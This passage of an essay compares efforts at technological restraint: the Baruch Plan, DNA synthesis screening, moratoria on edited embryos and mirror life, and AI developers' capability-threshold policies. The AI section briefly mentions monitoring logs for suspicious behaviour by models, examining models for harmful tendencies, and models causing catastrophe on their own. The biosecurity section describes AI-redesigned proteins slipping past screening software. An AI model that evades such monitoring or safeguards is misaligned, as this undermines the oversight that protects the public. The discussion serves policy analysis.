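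The Soviet government had some reasonable objections. Zaidi and Dafoe explain that Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet uranium early on, before the United States gave up anything comparable. If talks then collapsed, the Americans would know which sites to target. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that under the plan it would have to show both at once. America's allies also dominated the United Nations, so an "international" authority might not have seemed truly international to the Soviets.

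Better terms might not have helped, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on cables between Stalin and Vyacheslav Molotov, his foreign minister. In November 1946 Stalin let Molotov add international inspection to the Soviet proposal after the Americans criticised its absence. The cables show that both men followed the negotiations closely, but not that they wanted an agreement. Many American officials were lukewarm too, because the US Army was shrinking quickly and they saw the bomb as protection against a Soviet attack in Europe.

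### Could the original plan have worked?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined" because several causes would each probably have been enough. Even without Baruch's changes, Stalin would have had to admit foreign geologists and engineers and abandon his own bomb. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have done so. Zaidi and Dafoe can imagine success only if history had been very different, for example if Stalin had died in 1945 or the two countries had been equally strong.

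If both governments had accepted the plan, its value would have depended on how much warning it gave. Baruch thought a country that seized one of the Authority's plants could have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Other countries would presumably have rushed to use their own plants, so the plan might have delayed an arms race instead of preventing one. Even so, a world with no bombs and several months' warning would have been much safer than the one that followed, in which the two sides had more than 10,000 warheads by 1959.

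The plan was technically plausible for perhaps 10 or 20 years, but it had almost no chance politically. No country put it into effect, so its durability was never tested. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 left mines and plants under national control and relied on inspection, which the consultants had thought inadequate by itself. Hatz cites an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop others from getting the bomb.

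### How DNA companies came to screen orders

A biologist can now order a gene instead of extracting it from an organism. She sends the sequence to a company, which builds the DNA chemically and mails it to her. Scientists have published the genomes of many pathogens, so it is too late to keep those sequences secret, but companies can still refuse to sell the DNA.

In 2009 five gene synthesis companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common screening protocol. The industry had argued that year about whether software could screen orders alone or an expert had to examine suspicious matches. The consortium chose to include human review, although software alone would have been cheaper. The US government issued similar guidance in 2010, also voluntary.

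A company that follows the protocol checks who the customer is, whether the institution exists and whether either is on a government sanctions list. Software compares the requested sequence with databases of genes from dangerous organisms. Most orders match nothing of concern and go straight to production. If there is a match, a specialist decides whether the sequence is hazardous, since harmless organisms share many genes with harmful ones. The company may then ask the customer about the project and the laboratory's permits before deciding whether to fill the order. It keeps records and can report a suspicious request to the authorities.

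The consortium has long said that its members account for about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. The remaining 20 per cent matters more than its size suggests, because a buyer who expects to be refused can look for a company that doesn't screen orders. Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines that make DNA on the premises. As these improve, there will be more sites to monitor, and manufacturers may have to build screening into the machines.

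### The cost of being careful

A company that screens orders has to pay specialists, delay some legitimate orders and occasionally turn away a customer, so a competitor that doesn't screen can deliver faster and charge less. Buyers get nothing extra for the higher price, because the benefit of screening goes to the public.

The disadvantage grows as DNA gets cheaper. If one order in 50 needs an hour of a specialist's time, at $100, that adds an average of $2 per order, which is 0.2% of a $1,000 price but 10% of a $20 price. Better software can reduce false alarms, but a company under pressure to cut costs could also reduce them by making its software less sensitive.

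### Tests of screening

Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested the system in 2023 with the FBI's approval. They sent 38 companies orders that they thought careful screening should stop, and 36 filled them. The result is worrying but a poor measure of how often a real attacker would succeed. A company that checks its customer and decides the work is legitimate may fill an order it would refuse from a stranger.

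AI tools can design proteins that do the same thing as a known harmful protein but have a different sequence, and screening software that looks for resemblance to known genes may miss them. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, a Microsoft-led team including Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz used AI to redesign known harmful proteins on a computer, then ran the designs through four screening programs. Some of the programs missed many of the designs. The team told the developers and US officials before publishing, and most of the programs improved after an update. On average, they then caught about 97 per cent of the designs that seemed most likely to work.

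The researchers did not make the harmful proteins, so they could only predict which designs would work. They also restricted access to the most sensitive data, which readers must request through an independent biosecurity organisation.

An update can fix a known weakness, but designers will keep producing unfamiliar sequences. Tucholski (2026) argues that advances in DNA synthesis and design are undermining oversight based on particular sequences and organisms, and favours paying more attention to what a biological system does and how people will use it. This approach would suit novel designs better, but it is harder to automate than checking sequences against a list.

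### From voluntary screening to law

The US government first tried to use its position as a funder through a 2024 framework, which told federally funded researchers to buy DNA only from suppliers that screened orders. President Trump's May 2025 executive order on gain-of-function research told officials to revise the framework and add enforcement. As AEI explains in *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, they also had to plan how to cover buyers without federal money, whom the framework did not reach.

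A law could cover every supplier in the country. U.S. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) in January, and it went to the Senate's commerce committee. The bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make gene synthesis companies screen both orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*).

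Britain published voluntary screening guidance for companies and buyers in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed compulsory screening as part of a Biotech Act. The proposal needed approval from the European Parliament and member governments to become law.

Companies that already screen have mostly welcomed the prospect of rules that would also bind their competitors. They have a commercial interest in such a law because it would take away the price advantage of firms that don't screen. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026), which supports the Senate bill, says many leading American firms already meet the bill's standards, so most of the new cost would presumably fall on the others. Even with a national law, customers could still order from a country without one, unless governments also controlled imports of synthetic DNA.

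## Renouncing a product before it can be made: edited embryos and mirror life

Companies were already selling synthetic DNA by the time governments drafted rules on DNA screening, so every safeguard cost somebody money. When scientists renounce a product before anyone can make it, no factories have to close and few customers are disappointed. But nobody has seen the product do any harm either, and sceptics can fairly ask why research should stop because of something that may never exist.

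David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology's course is easy to change early on, but people know too little about its effects to say what should change. By the time the harm is clear, jobs and investments depend on the technology. Biologists have tried to act early twice in recent years, first over babies born from edited embryos and then over living cells built from mirror-image molecules.

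### Edits that children inherit

In 2012, Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues introduced CRISPR, a gene-editing method in which a guide molecule leads a cutting enzyme to a chosen place in the DNA. If doctors edit a sick adult's blood cells, the change ends with that patient, but editing an early embryo can change every cell of the resulting child, including the eggs or sperm. Later generations may then inherit the edit, along with any mistakes.

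In March 2015 two groups of scientists asked colleagues not to start pregnancies with edited embryos. Edward Lanphier, who ran a company with a rival editing method, and four co-authors published their appeal in *Nature*. They feared, among other things, that public anger over edited babies would hold back treatments for existing patients. A week later *Science* published an appeal by 18 authors, including Doudna and two of the organisers of Asilomar, Paul Berg and David Baltimore. They strongly discouraged any attempt, even in countries whose laws might permit it, while scientists and governments discussed the implications.

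That December the American and Chinese science academies and Britain's Royal Society held an international summit in Washington. The organisers, chaired by Baltimore, concluded that it would be "irresponsible to proceed with any clinical use of germline editing unless and until" researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". Any clinical use would also need regulatory oversight.

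The organisers judged that no proposed use yet met these criteria, and wanted the question revisited regularly. They did not say who would decide when the criteria had been met, or how to measure a consensus. In February 2017 a committee of the US National Academies gave a longer list of criteria under which clinical trials might be acceptable. For example, the edit would have to prevent a serious disease, and the parents would have to lack reasonable alternatives.

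### Did the conditions invite a claim to have met them?

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited in an attempt to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics can already prevent a father from passing on the virus by washing his sperm, so the editing exposed the twins to an unknown risk for little medical benefit. One twin had a change in only one of her two copies of the gene, which would not give full protection.

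In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him 3 million yuan. It found that he and two colleagues had forged ethics documents. A third edited child had been born by then. China later made it a specific crime to implant an edited embryo.

Some evidence suggests that the conditional wording encouraged him. The ethics approval he presented was dated March 2017, about three weeks after the National Academies committee published its criteria. He also published his own ethical principles in a journal in the same week as his announcement. He seems to have thought he could satisfy the conditions, or at least claim to. The summit's organisers had not named anyone to decide whether the conditions were met, so he could decide that himself.

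A flat prohibition might not have stopped him, however. Chinese guidelines from 2003 already forbade the use of edited embryos for reproduction, and he went ahead anyway, relying on forged papers. The vague wording may have mattered more for the people around him. Several American scientists knew what he was planning, and some advised against it, but none raised a public alarm. A clear ban that said where to report a breach would have made their duty more obvious. Baltimore called the episode "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community".

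He Jiankui spoke at the second international summit, in Hong Kong, three days after the news broke. The organisers condemned his experiment as irresponsible, but in the same statement they wrote that it was time to define a responsible pathway towards clinical trials.

### A halt with a date

In March 2019 Charpentier, Berg, Feng Zhang (another CRISPR pioneer), Eric Lander and 14 other scientists and ethicists called in *Nature* for a global moratorium. Each country would promise to allow no pregnancies with edited embryos for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a government could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, took part in international discussion for perhaps two years, and found that the use was justified and that its society broadly agreed. Laboratory research on embryos could continue. Unlike the summit's statement, the proposal specified a time period and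 made each national government responsible for the decision.

Baltimore thought a formal moratorium was too rigid for a fast-changing science, but Doudna argued later that year that moratoria were no longer strong enough. She wanted regulation with penalties such as losing funding and the chance to publish. Others pointed out that a moratorium would mostly restrict people whom the law already restricted. A 2020 survey by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found 96 countries with relevant policies, of which 75 prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos and none explicitly permitted them.

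Governments never adopted the global moratorium. In May 2025 three organisations representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year halt. Their members treat existing patients, so they also had a commercial reason to avoid another scandal in their field.

Two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced in 2025 that they would work on editing embryos to prevent inherited disease. Both promised to establish safety first. Preventive had raised about $30 million, and its founder, Lucas Harrington, had trained in Doudna's laboratory. Since late 2015 Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, so a company would probably have to run one abroad.

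No signatory of the 2015 appeals appears to have broken them, but He's experiment breached the restraint they had asked for, even though the estimated danger had not fallen. The restraint has therefore eroded, but only in one known case. A 2025 call for a halt also had to contend with firms, investors and hopeful parents, most of whom were not involved ten years earlier.

### Cells in the mirror

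Many biological molecules are chiral, meaning that, like a left and a right hand, they cannot be turned to match their mirror image. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and its DNA and RNA from right-handed components. In a mirror bacterium, all of these would be reversed. Existing life could not evolve into one, because evolution works in small steps and a great many molecules would have to change at once. A mirror bacterium would therefore have to be made in a laboratory.

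In isolation, a mirror bacterium would behave like the ordinary bacterium it copied. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, worry about its encounters with other organisms. Immune systems detect and destroy invaders largely through molecules that fit targets of one handedness, as a glove fits one hand. If they responded weakly to mirror bacteria, the few that leaked through skin and gut, as ordinary microbes routinely do, could multiply inside the body instead of being cleared. Humans, animals and plants could all be vulnerable. Outdoors, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many other predators might be unable to digest them.

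Mirror bacteria would have trouble using much of the food that natural life produces, because its molecules have the wrong handedness. But some nutrients have no handedness, and *E. coli* can grow well on those alone. "Confronting risks of mirror life" concludes that lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species cannot be ruled out.

### How the people who wanted to build one changed their minds

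In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest daring projects for the National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria became a leading candidate. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute told Ornes (2026), in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. The bacteria might be used to make mirror-image drugs, which the body breaks down slowly. According to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, the foundation awarded $3 million that year to design, build and "safely deploy" synthetic mirror cells. Chinese and German agencies also funded mirror biology.

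In 1992, chemists at Purdue University published a brief warning that an escaped mirror organism would be immune to attack by normal life. The 2019 meeting did not discuss it. Glass recalled that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist attended. Chemists did not know how far biologists had come in building cells from scratch, and biologists did not know what large mirror molecules chemists could now make.

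The serious investigation began outside this group. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker interested in catastrophic risks, started funding Kevin Esvelt's biosecurity research, which included work on mirror life. In February 2022 Esvelt described his fears to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman consulted immunologists and ecologists with the same hope, but none could reassure him. Through late 2023 and early 2024 a growing group tried to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence. Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant, joined the effort and became convinced that the danger was real. Glass said he "started feeling ill" as he went through the arguments.

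Researchers like Adamala and Glass were giving up a goal of their own, so their reversals are good evidence that they were sincere. The reversals are weaker evidence that the danger is real, because the group reached agreement through argument and had nothing to test.

### What the 38 authors asked for

The group published its 38-author warning in *Science* in December 2024, with a separate 299-page technical report. It recommended that mirror organisms "should not be created" unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. It called on institutions not to permit research with that goal and on funders to announce that they would not fund it. The group also wanted to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell, and suggested monitoring purchases of the components of mirror DNA. It proposed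 no new restrictions on research into mirror molecules for other purposes.

Adamala and colleagues rejected biological containment, the solution favoured at Asilomar in 1975. Scientists could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient found only in the laboratory, but they argue that this would offer safety without security. The bacterium could evolve to survive without the nutrient, and once any mirror bacterium existed, somebody else could remove the safeguard fairly easily. Drugs and resistant crops could not protect whole ecosystems either.

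Like the 2015 summit statement, the recommendation has an exception but doesn't say who decides whether it applies. A scientist could claim to have the compelling evidence, but would find it much harder to proceed than He Jiankui did. He Jiankui needed only a cheap editing tool and the help of a fertility clinic. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) estimate in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* that a concerted effort to build mirror bacteria in under ten years might cost $500 million to $1 billion. Few people could raise that much without a large funder noticing.

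### From a paper to a campaign

Two of the authors reported in Think Global Health in 2025 that, to the best of their knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. After the 2025 Asilomar meeting, nearly 100 people signed an appeal against creating mirror life. The authors then planned conferences, first at the Institut Pasteur in Paris that June and later in Manchester and Singapore. At the Manchester conference in September, scientists discussed which kinds of enabling research to put off limits.

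Funders have responded unevenly. Several US funders, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, have refused to support work leading to a mirror microbe, and in July 2026 the US government barred federal money for creating mirror organisms. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* notes that Britain's main public research funder simply added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

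International bodies have made stronger statements. UNESCO, through its ethics committee, recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror-life cells. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) found few foreseeable benefits beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition. *Mirror Life*, published in March 2026 by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called for "red lines" and suggested a dedicated global forum to define them. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Advances and risks in mirror life research*, prepared for the European Commission in October, likewise urged policymakers to discuss stopping points now. None of these bodies can make a laboratory comply. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, a group is drafting more detailed policies. Its four co-chairs include the presidents of the European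 Research Council and of a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Shenzhen.

The endorsements are somewhat less independent than their number suggests. Several of the authors advise the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that asked the US National Academies to hold a workshop and provides the secretariat for the Carnegie group. Its funders include Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a panel in Geneva, reports that public agencies paid for the early science, while philanthropies, many of them concerned with existential risk, have backed the warnings. A common funder makes outside checks more valuable, though it does not make an argument wrong. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety carried out such a check in 2025 and supported the main findings.

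The restraint has not yet been tested much, because nobody can yet build a mirror bacterium. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND on 17 November 2026, estimated that it could become possible in ten to 30 years. Sebastian Oehm, one of the 38 authors, told BBC Science Focus in *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (2026) that scientists had neither mirror versions of all of a cell's parts nor a way to assemble any living cell from non-living parts. But Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* quotes the geneticist George Church, another of the 38, as saying that someone "sufficiently mischievous" could already start from the published work.

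### Doubts about the danger

David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, thinks the evidence that mirror organisms could evade the immune system is not strong. In some animal studies, short chains of mirror amino acids provoked strong immune responses. Several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness, and he expects chemists could make mirror versions of others fairly easily. He thinks mirror organisms would probably be far less virulent than existing drug-resistant germs. Other critics note that some sugar molecules on natural pathogens come in both left- and right-handed forms, and that the immune system recognises both.

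These are serious objections to parts of the argument. Adamala and colleagues cite contrary experiments in which mirror proteins resisted being cut up, a step that normally precedes an antibody response, and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Timothy Hand, an immunologist who at first shared the critics' view, came to think the problem would start earlier, because the cells that first detect an invader also rely on chiral receptors. Antibiotics could save some patients but could not protect forests or fisheries.

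The ecology of mirror organisms is even less certain. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the record of the September 2025 workshop, lists basic questions that participants could not answer, including whether mirror organisms could survive outdoors, compete for food or escape predators. One participant warned against reasoning only from existing bacteria, since those are the ones that survived, and most new arrivals in an ecosystem may die out.

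Esvelt replies that no one has seriously challenged the central hypothesis, and that a small fraction of the economy is not worth risking humanity's whole future. Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Ornes that mirror life was at about "position 382 on my list" of threats to the human race. Experiments can narrow the question but not fully settle it, because a direct test would require making a mirror organism. Some organisations now offer grants to study how immune systems respond to mirror molecules and which antibiotics would work, and researchers can do this without building a mirror cell.

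The doubts weaken confident predictions of catastrophe more than they weaken the case for renunciation. Chemists can already make mirror molecules without mirror bacteria, so giving up the bacteria sacrifices little, and even a modest chance of an irreversible disaster would outweigh that loss. This argument gets weaker as the ban extends to research with benefits of its own.

### Where to stop

Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, makes mirror-image molecules. He calls mirror organisms "far beyond the reach of present-day science" and considers it premature to call for a broad moratorium on early-stage research. Mirror versions of proteins and peptides tend to last longer in the body and provoke less immune reaction, which could make them good drugs, but the skills used to make them can also be used to make parts for a mirror cell.

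The dispute centres on the ribosome, the structure that reads genetic instructions and assembles proteins. It contains more than 50 proteins folded together with RNA, and nobody has yet made a synthetic one of either handedness that works well enough for a cell. Zhu wants to develop a mirror ribosome because it could make long mirror proteins more efficiently than chemists can, and he thinks it would still be far from a living organism. Adamala would stop before making one, because she thinks getting from there to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward.

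At the National Academies workshop, Ellington, despite his doubts about the threat, raised the possibility that a mirror ribosome might be a red line. He described how a mixture of purified protein-making parts could become able to copy itself and then be enclosed in a membrane. Another participant, Joel Schneider, thought significant technical hurdles might remain even then. A ban on mirror ribosomes would block the last hard step toward mirror life if Adamala is right, but would give up useful drugs for a small gain in safety if Schneider is.

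Paul-Enguerrand Fady, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, would prefer that nobody made mirror ribosomes but could accept them if nobody ever put them into a cell. That compromise depends on everyone who has a working mirror ribosome keeping it out of cells. He suggests starting with a global moratorium on research explicitly intended to advance mirror cells, and leaving the harder cases to later conferences. Such a moratorium would be easy to agree on because almost nobody would have to stop their work. It would also not cover researchers who make the same components for other reasons.

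One proposal would restrict materials, regardless of what researchers intend. DNA companies could sell mirror DNA containing a few genes, but not a whole genome or a large part of one. The rule would not affect most drug research, and suppliers could check the length of an order more easily than a customer's motives. But it would need companies everywhere to cooperate, and it would not settle what to do about ribosomes.

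Oehm favours drawing the line well short of a living cell, because even a small breach of a rule set just before the disaster could cause it. He warned in July 2026 that research was already eroding some of the possible lines before scientists had decided whether they needed them.

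## Setting thresholds and limiting release: AI developers' own rules

Biologists can spend years debating where to stop work toward a mirror bacterium because nobody can build one yet, but AI companies have to set limits on a technology they already sell. Their models gain abilities every few months, and developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. Most of the rules they now write for themselves therefore commit the company to add safeguards or stop if a model reaches a specified level of dangerous ability. Before settling on this approach, AI researchers tried general principles, a delayed release and an appeal for a pause.

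### Principles, a delayed release and a call to pause

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, invited AI researchers, executives and academics to Asilomar, the site of the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA. They agreed on 23 principles, including that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and that systems designed to improve themselves should be subject to strict controls. Thousands of people signed the principles, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI.

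Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, argue that the organisers copied both the name and the weaknesses of the first Asilomar meeting. An invitation-only meeting again let people with a stake in a technology set the terms of debate about it. They also find many of the principles vague, which is hard to dispute. Unlike the 1975 statement, the AI principles named no experiments or safeguards, so it is unclear what would have breached them.

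In February 2019, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs, because it worried that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It published only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It released the second version in May, the third in August and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers had complained that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to get attention, or that it was keeping outsiders from studying the model.

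In August 2019, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full model, which they estimated had cost about $50,000 in cloud computing to train. OpenAI's restriction had gained it about six months. OpenAI had watched for misuse between releases and relaxed the restriction partly on that evidence, but withholding the last version would have achieved little once the copy was public.

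In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Blue and Hogan point out that this reversed the order of events in the 1970s, when the biologists stopped work to give themselves time to write rules. FLI had published its principles years before it asked anyone to stop.

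Elon Musk and more than 1,000 other researchers and executives signed the letter, according to the news story *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026). Few of them could have stopped the work. Musk had co-founded OpenAI but no longer had a say in it, and he was setting up a rival, xAI. Emad Mostaque ran Stability AI, which was best known for image generation. Some researchers at DeepMind signed, as did prominent academics such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, and their companies were the closest to training a stronger model than GPT-4. By contrast, several signers of the 1974 letter had agreed to delay their own work as they asked others to do.

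Critics objected that a pause would slow innovation and help whoever ignored it. No leading laboratory paused, so no regime took effect.

### How a threshold policy works

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. At a summit in Seoul later that month, 16 companies from several countries, including Zhipu AI from China, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The commitments had no legal force, and each company chose its own thresholds.

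Such a policy needs four things: a specified level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold; a test to show whether a model has reached that level; a safeguard that the result triggers; and somebody with the authority to decide.

One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards include tighter security around the model's weights, as well as classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. In May 2025 Anthropic applied these safeguards, which it calls ASL-3, to its model Claude Opus 4. Its tests had not shown that the model had crossed the threshold, but the company could no longer rule it out. This is good evidence that a threshold policy can make a company accept extra costs before the danger is certain.

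Eight days earlier, however, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 requirements. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders who might steal a model. The company reasoned that few employees could do this, and that the main danger came from large numbers of users with access to an unguarded model. That may be right, but the argument concerned existing risks and cited no new measurements, and Anthropic made the change just before the standard took effect.

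Testing is the least reliable part of these policies. A model may score low only because the testers prompted it poorly, so a company that tests in a hurry is more likely to conclude that its model is safe. When Anthropic reviewed its compliance after the first year, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and in one field the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. The company judged that these lapses had created minimal risk at most. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and stopped requiring a fixed margin, because nobody could predict one with confidence.

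### One threshold, step by step

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, includes a threshold for AI that automates research and development. The company worries that if models do much of the work of building better ones, every other danger the policy covers could develop very quickly.

Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It will also consider the threshold met if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. For this, the company must observe or expect capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power,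 must plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

Doubling the rate of progress is a higher bar than it sounds, because gains multiply from year to year. In the policy's example of a normal year, a developer uses three times as much computing power and its algorithms become three times as efficient, which is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing (3 × 3). A developer moving at double the rate would make two years of progress in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) rather than an 18-fold one. In general, if the normal yearly gain is *g* and progress speeds up by a factor of *k*, the new yearly gain is *g* to the power *k*.

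No test can measure this directly, so staff have to compare actual progress with an estimate of how fast the company would have progressed without AI. Anthropic has also revised the definition twice since February. In April it clarified that it meant double the progress in capabilities, not double the productivity of researchers. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if AI had made that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. The July change fits the company's aim of detecting the start of runaway self-improvement, but it also means that AI could be doing most of the research without meeting the threshold, as long as progress in other areas slowed enough to offset AI's contribution.

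Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to:

- complete ambitious "moonshot" research projects on protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers
- log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models
- examine its models systematically for harmful tendencies, partly by studying their internal workings
- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to look for them
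- publish reports on all this, subject to review by at least one disinterested outside expert

The list does not include stopping. A separate column sets out what Anthropic thinks every leading developer should do at this point. Each should make a strong argument that neither malicious employees nor even attackers backed by a powerful state could steal or misuse its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one on their own. Anthropic does not guarantee that it will meet this standard.

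Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether work can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board's members. The board and trust have to approve the decision only if it depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other companies' models. As under NIH's 1976 guidelines, people who want the work to continue make the first judgement about its danger.

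### Dropping the promise to stop alone

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic wrote in the new version that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally".

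Anthropic explained this as a collective action problem, because the public faces the combined risk from every developer's models. If one company stopped while others continued with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

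Anthropic retained some conditional promises. It will delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if all competitors at that level have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. Judging whether either condition applies requires knowledge of other companies' unreleased models, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack this information. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, a freedom any company has with or without a policy.

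OpenAI had taken a smaller step in the same direction in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The history of other technologies supports part of Anthropic's reasoning. Paul Berg's laboratory fell behind when it gave up its experiment alone, and Szilard's pact failed because the Paris physicists would not join. But every other developer can make the same argument, and if each will stop only when its rivals do, none has a reason to stop first. Keeping a promise to stop alone puts a company at a disadvantage, but the promise gives competitors some assurance that they would not lose everything by stopping too.

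In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, says he thinks a leading company can also influence its rivals through a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He argues that the effect is stronger if Anthropic is in the lead, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

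Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this means racing to build superintelligence in order to set an example. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, considers Anthropic's own safety standards "woefully inadequate", so he thinks competitors who copied them would still be taking far too much risk. He also notes Amodei's concession that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei's recruiting story is plausible, but it shows only that rivals adopt practices that help them hire, and a long pause would be much harder to spread that way.

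The commitment eroded, under the definitions used for the earlier cases. Anthropic gave competition as its reason and did not argue that the danger had fallen. If anything, its estimate of the danger was rising. Two weeks before the change, it wrote that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to confidently rule out that its models had reached the old threshold for automated research. The new policy added some useful checks, including regular public risk reports and outside review of some of them. These make it easier to see what risks the company is taking, but they do not oblige it to stop.

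### What happened when Anthropic met its threshold

Anthropic tested its new policy sooner than many people expected. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared three versions of the company's filing to sell shares to the public. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before. On 10 November, it announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

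Outsiders had already suggested that the threshold was close. In August Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. With the ninefold yearly gain in the policy's example, that would mean a gain of about 76-fold, short of the 81-fold needed to cross the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

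Letting the decision rest on expectations was sensible, because by the time a faster trend shows up in test scores, the research that caused it is over. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic had METR withhold forecasts for future models, among other things, saying they could help other developers move faster. The public therefore cannot properly examine the reasoning behind the company's published conclusion.

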